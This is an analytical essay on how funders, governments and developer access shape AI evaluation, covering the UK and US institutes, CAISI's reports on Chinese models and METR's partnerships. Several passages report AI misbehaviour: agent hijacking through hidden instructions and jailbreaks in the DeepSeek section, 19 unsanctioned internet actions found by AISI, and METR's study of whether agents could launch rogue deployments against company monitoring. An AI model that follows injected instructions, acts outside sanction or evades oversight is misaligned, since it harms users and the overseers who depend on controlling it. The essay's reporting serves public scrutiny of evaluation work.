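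Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick measure. Those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their measure became standard even among scientists without industry money. When one funded researcher, R. A. Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

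Morganroth held his views before the companies hired him, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner therefore don't blame corruption. They argue that three conditions were enough: researchers disagreed about methods, productive researchers gained influence, and companies could choose whom to fund.

A simple calculation shows how fast this can work. Imagine two camps of AI evaluators with 16 researchers each. Donors like the first camp's work, so it grows by half every round, while the second stays the same size. The first camp has 24 researchers after one round, then 36, 54 and 81. After four rounds it makes up 81 of the 97 researchers, or about 84% of the field. After *n* rounds its share is

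1.5ⁿ / (1.5ⁿ + 1)

Suppose the first camp finds a dangerous ability in 60% of the models it tests and the second camp finds one in 30%. If every researcher publishes equally often, the share of studies that report danger rises from 45% to 55%, even though the models are no more dangerous and no researcher has changed a method or a result.

The calculation leaves out learning, and honest scientists might notice the evidence and correct course. Holman and Bruner tested this with a computer simulation of 20 researchers who choose between a drug and no treatment. Patients do well 45% of the time with the drug and 50% of the time without it, but the researchers don't know this. In each round, they run trials of whichever option they think is better, share the results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

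The researchers' methods differ, so each option has a different success rate for each researcher, drawn at random around the true rate. A company looks for methods that make the drug look good. In one set of runs, it funds anyone whose methods show the drug working more than 48% of the time. The funding pays for up to 100 trials per round on top of the 50 to 100 that each researcher already runs, but it never changes a researcher's beliefs or methods.

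Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of one who remains. The newcomer's chance of copying a given researcher equals that researcher's share of all trials. A researcher whose funding raises their trials from 75 to 175 is therefore more than twice as likely to be copied as an unfunded colleague who still runs 75. Funding spreads the favoured methods and also adds to the evidence that everyone sees.

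Even modest funding made the group much less likely to settle on the better option. The more the researchers' methods differed, the worse the group did, with or without the company. When everyone used the same methods, the company had nothing to choose between, so its money had no effect.

Adding a neutral public funder could make matters worse. In the simulation, this funder supported anyone who ran at least 75 trials per round. A researcher who ran 60 trials alone and 20 more with company money would qualify, but a colleague who also ran 60 trials alone and had no company money would not. Results improved when the public funder ignored trials that the company had paid for. A donor who backs the evaluators with the most publications could make the same mistake, because earlier donors may have paid for that work.

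### What the model assumes

Holman and Bruner's simulation assumes that the favoured method is the worse one. It shows that selective funding can mislead an honest field, but not how often this happens. If a donor favours more accurate methods, the same process moves a field towards the truth. A donor's record of backing one type of evaluator is therefore evidence of selection, but finding evidence of bias would require comparing the methods.

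Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in the simulation knows how each scientist's methods lean, which no real funder does. In their own version, with 100 scientists, the funder starts without this knowledge and learns from the results of the people it funds. It still pulls the group away from the truth, and again does so more easily when methods vary more, but only if it experiments, which it does by making half of its choices at random. The funder can also afford to support every scientist, which few donors can.

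Several things could stop the process in AI evaluation. The second camp might find another source of money. If that let it grow by a quarter each round, the first camp would have about 67% of the field after four rounds instead of 84%. Growth might stall because there are too few people to hire. A decisive test could settle which methods are right, as the 1989 trial did for the heart drugs, although its result came too late for many patients. It's hard to say what the equivalent of counting deaths would be for a question such as whether AI agents might escape human control.

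Readers can also avoid being misled by the rise from 45% to 55% if they sort the studies by method instead of just counting them. They would then find that each camp's results are the same as before.

### Who pays for AI safety research

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory for people seeking grants, gives rough figures for eleven funders. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information. The table shows six of these funders, with their priorities as the funders state them or as the directory summarizes them.

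| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Priorities in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Misuse, accidents, loss of control |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises large donors; runs funds for frontier AI and digital minds |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly threats to humanity's survival |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
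| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research on AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |

Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three quarters of the listed total for 2025. Its figure covers only grants it has published, and some money may appear twice because funders give to each other. If the forecasts are right, its share would fall to a little over half in 2026, mainly because of Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. Some of those forecasts are crude. Longview's, for example, doubles the amount it reported for the first half of the year.

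Evaluators have fewer independent sources of money than the list of funders suggests. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Moskovitz and Tallinn are both helping to start a new fund, Lightcone Commons, which uses SFF's method of choosing grants. An evaluator turned down by one fund may find that the next fund it applies to has the same donor.

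The way donors choose recipients also affects who does the research. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research, so a group it hasn't noticed may have little chance of funding. SFF takes applications and asks several recommenders to review them. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes a plan for six recommenders and $10 million to $20 million for the largest part of the round. Recommenders who disagree about methods could keep one person's taste from deciding which groups grow, but having more recommenders would help little if a fund chose people who shared its outlook.

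In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also began to let its funder promise to match outside donations to a chosen group, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Matching gives other donors a reason to support groups that SFF's funder already likes. This is useful if the funder chose well, but it makes donors' choices less independent.

These donors want different things. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Schmidt Sciences' AI work is mostly about beneficial uses and faster progress, and safety research is a smaller part of it. An evaluator that depends on one of these donors has an incentive to pick questions that fit that donor's concerns, though readers can't tell from a list of grants whether it has done so.

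Some donors may also gain financially from the companies being evaluated. The clearest case is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Evidence that OpenAI's models are dangerous could reduce the value of the foundation's assets, so its grants to evaluators would create a conflict of interest. A policy of refusing money from AI companies might not exclude these grants, because the foundation is legally a charity. Macroscopic also makes for-profit investments in its areas of interest, but that doesn't necessarily mean it holds shares in an AI developer.

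For other donors, a claim about shares is only as reliable as the record that supports it. A company's funding announcement can show that someone invested, but not that they still own the shares. American private foundations list their investments in tax filings, but these leave out what the founder owns personally. Without a current filing or a statement from the donor, a past investment is a reason to ask about a conflict of interest, but it doesn't establish that one still exists.

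### Which risks receive little

Most of the money in the table goes to work on severe harm from advanced AI. Coefficient Giving's fund page, as copied by the Longterm Wiki, lists misuse, accidents and loss of control as serious risks. Smaller donors often have similar priorities. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a fund for technical safety and governance. The fund expects only a small minority of its grants to go to topics outside global catastrophes, such as whether AI systems could have feelings.

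The directory does not mention discrimination, privacy, energy use or the conditions of data workers among any funder's priorities. But it lists only AI safety funders, so it would miss a foundation that funds work on discrimination under another heading. SFF has also had a separate fairness track since at least 2025, which might cover some of these subjects.

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, also has interests beyond AI safety. In 2026, it invited proposals on how AI could affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries, and expected to spend $10 million to $30 million on them, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That is 1% to 3% of what the directory expects it to give for AI safety that year.

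Counting evaluations instead of grants gives a different view of what the field neglects. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They checked these for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

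For each subject, a report scored 0 if it left the subject out, 1 if it mentioned it vaguely, 2 if it gave a result with little explanation, and 3 if it gave a result with enough detail to understand it. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

This difference comes partly from how the researchers collected the evidence. They found most third-party studies by searching for the seven subjects, so a study that ignored them never entered the comparison. A developer got a zero for every subject missing from its report. Outsiders who test for social harms do seem to explain their work much more fully than developers do, but we can't conclude from these figures that they cover the harms more than three times as well. The scores rate how detailed a report is, not whether its test was sound. Companies' release reports alone averaged only 0.56, so the developers' average also seems to include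 reports published after release.

For Google's models, outsiders produced 127 evaluations of sensitive content, 27 of bias and none of labour conditions. Only about 8% of developers' release reports mentioned labour. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for hate speech, but a study of data workers usually requires the developer to disclose whom it employs and on what terms, so more grants alone would probably not fill the gap.

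Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. This is fairly direct evidence of bias in which topics developers cover in their self-reports, because they had already shown they could report these costs.

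The evidence about donors is much weaker. Reuel and colleagues recorded who carried out each evaluation but not who paid for it. They also left out reports that developers produced with METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, because those reports covered other subjects, such as biological weapons. We therefore can't tell from their data whether donations for work on catastrophic risks drew researchers away from social harms. Outsiders did publish many detailed studies of bias and harmful content, so these subjects are being studied even if few safety grants go to them.

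Some of the researchers had helped build models or run evaluations that the study scored, and one of the two lead authors from outside Stanford works at Hugging Face. The team disclosed these ties in general terms and scored everyone by the same procedure. Hugging Face's models averaged only 0.43, which gives no sign of favouritism.

### Who gets to choose the question

Grants and free resources also affect who can run an evaluation at all. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve projects that evaluated AI in African settings between 2022 and 2025. They distinguished control over a test's design from control over the resources it needs, such as computing power, data, money and access to models.

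African researchers could often design evaluations but lacked the resources to run them. The research community Masakhane designed Uhura, a benchmark in African languages, but relied on free credits from OpenAI to run some of the models. Uhura translates existing English benchmarks, so its questions may not reflect the problems that matter most where the languages are spoken. Another benchmark, IrokoBench, needed short-term support from five sources.

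The study rated only two projects as highly independent. One, Sunbird AI in Uganda, paid for its computing with a Hewlett Foundation grant. The other, SAfriSenti in South Africa, used university hardware and rented some computing, with no outside funding. Teams that designed their own tests but didn't control their resources were never rated above partly independent.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that part of this result follows from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own money, since the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. They count free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. These definitions are reasonable for one project, but they leave out the donor's choice of whom to fund and whether to fund them again. A grantee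 who fully controls a test can still choose the next question with the donor in mind.

None of the twelve projects had secure support beyond its end date. Adan and colleagues conclude that project grants can pay for good individual evaluations but are poorly suited to monitoring models over several years. Such grants favour questions that a team can answer before the money runs out, as drug companies once favoured a measure that took days over one that took years. A donor who prefers short projects may therefore influence which questions are studied, even with no preference about the subject.

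More money does not solve the problem if someone else controls how the research is done. In a joint test by government institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but others ran the models and decided how to score the answers. The automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan team was well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring system.

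### Whether donors are filling a gap

Donors can reply that they are supposed to be selective. Companies pay for tests that help sell products, and governments test what officials consider urgent, so a careful donor looks for important questions that neither will pay for. On this view, donors who concentrate on loss of control may be correcting a bias in the research agenda.

Suppose companies and governments spend $90 million on testing for everyday faults and $10 million on testing for loss of control. A donor then adds $20 million, all for loss of control. Loss of control's share of the field's spending rises only from 10% to 25%, even though the donor's own spending looks one-sided. Judging whether a donor distorts the agenda therefore requires looking at everyone's spending on each question, not just the donor's grants.

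Some evidence supports this reply. METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research directions it finds most promising. The interviews with developers also suggest that companies skip tests with no commercial or legal benefit. METR has an obvious interest in praising its donors' approach, but it is hard to see which customer would pay for a public report on whether the leading developers might lose control of their systems.

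The argument is weaker for risks that others have started to fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists grants for tests of hacking ability and of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. A donor who began paying for such tests when few others did may now be one of many. It might be better to fund efforts to obtain information about data workers or energy use that the public needs and companies don't disclose, although this would probably mean paying for campaigns or legal work.

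The reply also assumes that donors know which neglected questions are important. If donors learn how serious a risk is mainly from groups they fund, their grants can influence the evidence they use to choose the next ones. In the example with two camps, a donor who counted studies would see the share reporting danger rise from 45% to 55% and might reasonably decide to give more, so the biased answers would start to affect which questions are studied.

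Donors could reduce this risk by paying critics of their favoured methods to work on the same question. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest choosing some grants by lottery, after experts have removed the weak proposals. In their simulation, random selection made it harder for the company to mislead the group. Holman and Bruner found a similar effect from the public funder that ignored company-sponsored work, but that funder had to know who had paid for what, and real disclosures are often incomplete. A lottery doesn't need that information, but it would sometimes pass over the best applicant, which is a real drawback in a field where only a few groups can test the most advanced models.

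## How government priorities shape what public institutes test

A government can pay for tests that neither companies nor donors want to fund, and a public evaluator doesn't depend on clients for repeat business. But politicians set its remit and budget, and it usually needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. It also recruits from the companies whose models it tests.

Britain opened the first state-backed AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States set up its own under President Biden. Both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025. The British body became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

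### Money, access and staff

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name, argued that outside evaluations often earn trust through their "absence of conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". This is fair as far as fees are concerned, but a conflict of interest can also be political. A minister may want AI companies to invest in the country, and may prefer that the institute doesn't embarrass them. In February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

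Congress gave CAISI only $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million by including half of a two-year government loan. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. With so little money, CAISI can do few tests beyond those its political superiors ask for, even if nobody interferes with the results.

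CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it announced new testing agreements with developers. Under these agreements, developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and some tests can take place in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new terms reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. A change in government policy can therefore change the terms of access.

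The timing of access also affects what an institute can test. AISI estimated that its quickest automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, while its most thorough tests could take several weeks. A developer that hands over a model ten days before launch therefore rules out the most thorough tests, even if it doesn't intend to.

Michael Kratsios, the president's top science official, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come for "tours of duty". CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Few people without such experience could do his job well. But an official on a short tour may expect to work for a developer afterwards, and so has an incentive not to antagonize developers.

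An official can also lose their job because of a background in industry. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

Developers also take an interest in the institute's budget. OpenAI called for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities in June 2026, when national security officials were gaining influence over model testing. OpenAI may simply want competent testing, but it may also prefer CAISI's testers, whom it already knows, over the security agencies.

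### From safety to security in Britain

In *Early lessons*, the British institute listed four priorities: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Under misuse, it concentrated on hacking and on chemical and biological weapons. Societal impacts included whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe. By then the institute had reported tests of four large language models and released Inspect, free software for running evaluations.

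When the government renamed the institute, it also described the institute's work more narrowly. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also created a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. A government statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

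The institute's work probably changed less than its name. Weapons and hacking were already priorities, and the societal impacts team had begun to look at criminal misuse. Bias was not on the earlier list of priorities, but it could have fit under societal impacts. The statement made that harder, because a team that wanted to study discrimination would have to justify working on something the government had publicly excluded.

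The loss of human control over AI stayed within the remit. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. It also promised to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

Some critics were more worried about whom the institute would work with. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. AI Now saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of advanced AI, which AI Now considers a security risk in themselves. If AISI helps the armed forces adopt these systems, the government has a stake in AISI finding them reliable. But the armed forces also want accurate tests, since they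 will suffer if a system fails.

AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of the British government, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. According to Transformer, such links give AISI's findings more influence than CAISI's. These links also give ministers more opportunities to influence AISI. Its stated mission remains broad. UK AISI's *AI Security Institute* describes the mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce them.

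### From safety to standards in the United States

Under Biden, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the American institute and follow the government's guidelines on testing and transparency. The Trump administration made the institute, now called CAISI, the industry's main point of contact in government and gave it a role in securing "American leadership in AI". The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directs CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. CAISI must also assess foreign influence and the state of international competition in AI.

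As in Britain, some of the old subjects remained. In May 2026, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of a related group of companies and researchers, but the renamed group still included teams on bias and on chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. An institute's name therefore doesn't reliably show everything its staff work on.

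In 2026, the White House took more control over what CAISI published. Officials told it to remove the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June they told it to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally.

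The order asked companies to submit advanced models for voluntary government testing up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. The administration finished a framework for these tests in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Five Democratic senators had already complained of a "black-box" process, as MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports.

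Security is a legitimate reason for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into software could help attackers. That risk doesn't explain why the public can't see the rules for choosing and testing models.

In June the government made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Transformer reports that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on that decision. Still, a developer that fears a similar order has less reason to volunteer an early model, which could make it harder for CAISI to get access.

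Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Raman, who heads NIST, became acting director. By October the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matched an executive order of 29 September that directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

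That month the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director and, by AP's account, had stopped publishing its research.

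Critics in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Nobody AP quoted gave an example of an altered finding. There is much stronger evidence that officials controlled which reports came out, though some of it comes from unnamed sources.

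### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI began carrying out the Action Plan's instruction in September 2025 with a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek. The table lists this report and four later ones.

| Published | Chinese model | What CAISI tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | DeepSeek behind in performance, cost, security and adoption |
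| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capabilities and agreement with Chinese government narratives | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine capability benchmarks | About eight months behind leading American models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capabilities, security and safeguards | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested jointly with AISI | Hacking ability and safeguards | Well behind the leading models, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

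In the 2025 report, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow those instructions.

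NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the report "is clear that American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Lutnick's department runs the institute and promotes American business, so he has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Some claims in the official summary go further than the numbers it gives, though his statement doesn't make the scores wrong.

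The summary claims, for example, that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. This claim is based on one American model that cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini. The comparison shows that a buyer could find a better deal, but not that American models in general were cheaper.

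With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This result may depend on how CAISI ran the models. In its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which included DeepSeek's V4 Pro for comparison, CAISI explains that it ran the Chinese models from downloaded copies and that tests through online services might give different results, especially on safeguards. An online service can add filters that a downloaded copy lacks. If CAISI used the same method in 2025, its result is a good guide to what someone could do with the downloaded model, but a customer of DeepSeek's online service might have seen a different one.

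CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. This matters to anyone who relies on a chatbot for news. But the Action Plan called only for evaluating foreign influence, and the summary gives no comparable result for narratives favoured by the US government. The choice of question is therefore biased, even if CAISI scored every answer fairly. NIST's report on Kimi K2 Thinking included a similar "CCP alignment score".

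The later reports are harder to dismiss as advocacy. In July 2026, CAISI found that no publicly available agent hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI also took steps that an evaluator who only wanted a bad score could have skipped. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's own benchmark results, and it used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, without which the scores were 5–10% lower.

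To compare models over time, CAISI combines many benchmarks into one score. A lead of *d* points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by

10^(*d*/400)

If a model solves half of a set of similar tasks, its odds of solving any one of them are 1 to 1. A model that scores 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and should solve about 91% of them. CAISI can estimate how far a model lags by finding an earlier American model with a similar score. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier, in December 2025. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier, in February. These gaps depend on which benchmarks CAISI includes.

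The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 depends heavily on which software engineering test is used. In NIST's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. DeepSeek's training data may have included answers to the public test, which would make the private result more informative. PortBench may also suit American models better for some other reason. Other laboratories can download the Chinese model and rerun the public test, but they can't check the PortBench result without CAISI's help.

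The British and American institutes worked together to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 failed to use any of them to run its own code, while the most capable models succeeded with 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

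The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated network had no defenders and that Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on that benchmark, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's own report earlier that month. The difference is too small to affect the ranking, but it shows why a gap of two or three points between models in different reports means little. A joint test gives some protection against one government's preferences, although it isn't an independent replication.

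### How much the public learns about American models

Both July reports appeared after officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July but cites a market value from 17 July, and the Kimi K3 report came out on 23 July. Either the halt had exceptions or officials lifted it for a time. Either way, both reports were about Chinese models.

CAISI tests American models a lot, and its 40 or more evaluations have included models that companies had not yet released. American models also appear in its reports on Chinese models, sometimes with alarming results. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 57.2% of the possible steps towards working attacks on Chrome, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. For these capability tests, CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to find out the most they could do, so the public versions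 would probably have refused more requests.

The American model's higher score on a hacking test can support opposite political messages, because it shows both that the model is more advanced and that it could do more damage in the wrong hands. When a commerce secretary presents the gap as American dominance, readers may miss the danger. A report about Mythos Preview would probably have given more space to that danger and to how well the model's safeguards contained it.

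Public scrutiny of Chinese and American models has been unequal, but part of the difference has an innocent explanation. CAISI can download an open-weight model, one whose developer releases its parameters, and test it without the developer's permission. To test an unreleased American model, it needs the company's cooperation, and publishing a harsh report could make the next agreement harder to reach. The Action Plan also specifically tells CAISI to publish on Chinese models. Even an institute with no wish to flatter American companies would probably have produced a lopsided public record under these conditions.

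CAISI could still test American models that are already on sale, using the same paid services as any customer, and publish the results. If these reports were as detailed as its reports on Chinese models, readers could better judge whether the Chinese models are unusually risky.

### When British findings are unwelcome to developers

AISI also depends on voluntary access, but it has produced results that its partners probably did not want. In August 2026 it reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet across 122 test runs. That is about one action for every six runs, though the share of runs affected could be lower if some runs included several. Transformer also reports that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

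These cases are good evidence that depending on access does not always silence a public institute. They are weaker evidence that AISI has more freedom than CAISI, because developers choose what goes into their own documents and some of CAISI's findings may be classified. A company may also be happy to list a weakness it fixed before launch, because this suggests its testing works. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety work, and this may affect Transformer's view of how much government testing is needed.

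Readers also cannot assume that AISI publishes everything. *Early lessons* counts AISI's reported results on four models separately from the "several pre-deployment tests" it had conducted, and does not claim that those tests were published. If an institute evaluated twenty models and published results for only five, readers could not tell whether the other fifteen had done better or worse. A public list of completed tests, with model names withheld until release where necessary, would solve part of this problem without revealing how to attack a model.

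AISI also receives some outside support. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund AISI launched in 2025 for research on keeping AI under control. Along with AISI's need for access, this support gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, a company it evaluates. However, the support is for research grants rather than a fee for testing Anthropic's models, and the British government could probably replace it.

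A U.S. House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether, because the department's role in promoting business can conflict with finding faults in companies' products.

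A legal basis would make it harder for an administration to abolish CAISI or quietly change its duties. More money would let it test things its political superiors had not asked for. But unless the law also required publication and access, the White House could still hold back a report and developers could still refuse access.

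## How control of access decides what can be published

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it could not do most of them without a developer's help. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, and 19 of them were partnerships with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download.

A developer that agrees to an assessment can still limit its scope and which model versions, records and employees the evaluator can access. It can also ask for the right to redact or approve the report, or to withdraw before publication. Even if it asks for none of these rights, it can decline to take part next time.

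### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR negotiated terms like these with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between 16 February and 16 March, it assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a rogue deployment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out in May and includes a long footnote on how the companies' cooperation affected the work.

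Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. The companies also supplied unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which parts of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

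No company had the right to approve that public report. The companies received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR calls this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements, some of which required it to submit reports for approval. But it says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

METR judged small rogue deployments plausible but concluded that the agents lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It later told its supporters that deep access had let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR had an interest in praising the project to its donors, but tests of public models alone could hardly have supported a conclusion about how well four companies monitored their own agents.

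### What an evaluator can examine

An evaluation can only support conclusions about what falls within its scope. The Frontier Risk Report covered each company's internal use of AI rather than a single model. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with METR is narrower. In the first phase, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. But according to the blog thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed, and METR had asked to analyse internal incidents.

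One reason to start with the largest run is that its problems could affect OpenAI's most capable models. But if METR finds few problems there, that won't show whether other runs went as well.

A company can also narrow an evaluation's scope by supplying the list of claims to check. In 2025, OpenAI described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or provide more evidence for them. An evaluator who works only from such a list may miss a problem that nobody made a claim about.

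The version that evaluators test also matters, because further training can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers both early checkpoints of o3, which are copies saved during training, and the final launch candidates. Early checkpoints give testers more time, but testers need the final version to confirm that their results still hold.

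When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version (apparently without the usual safeguards), and the model's unedited reasoning, according to METR (2026). For the Frontier Risk Report, METR needed each company's most capable internal model. Outsiders can do little to confirm which model that is, so METR probably had to rely on the companies' word.

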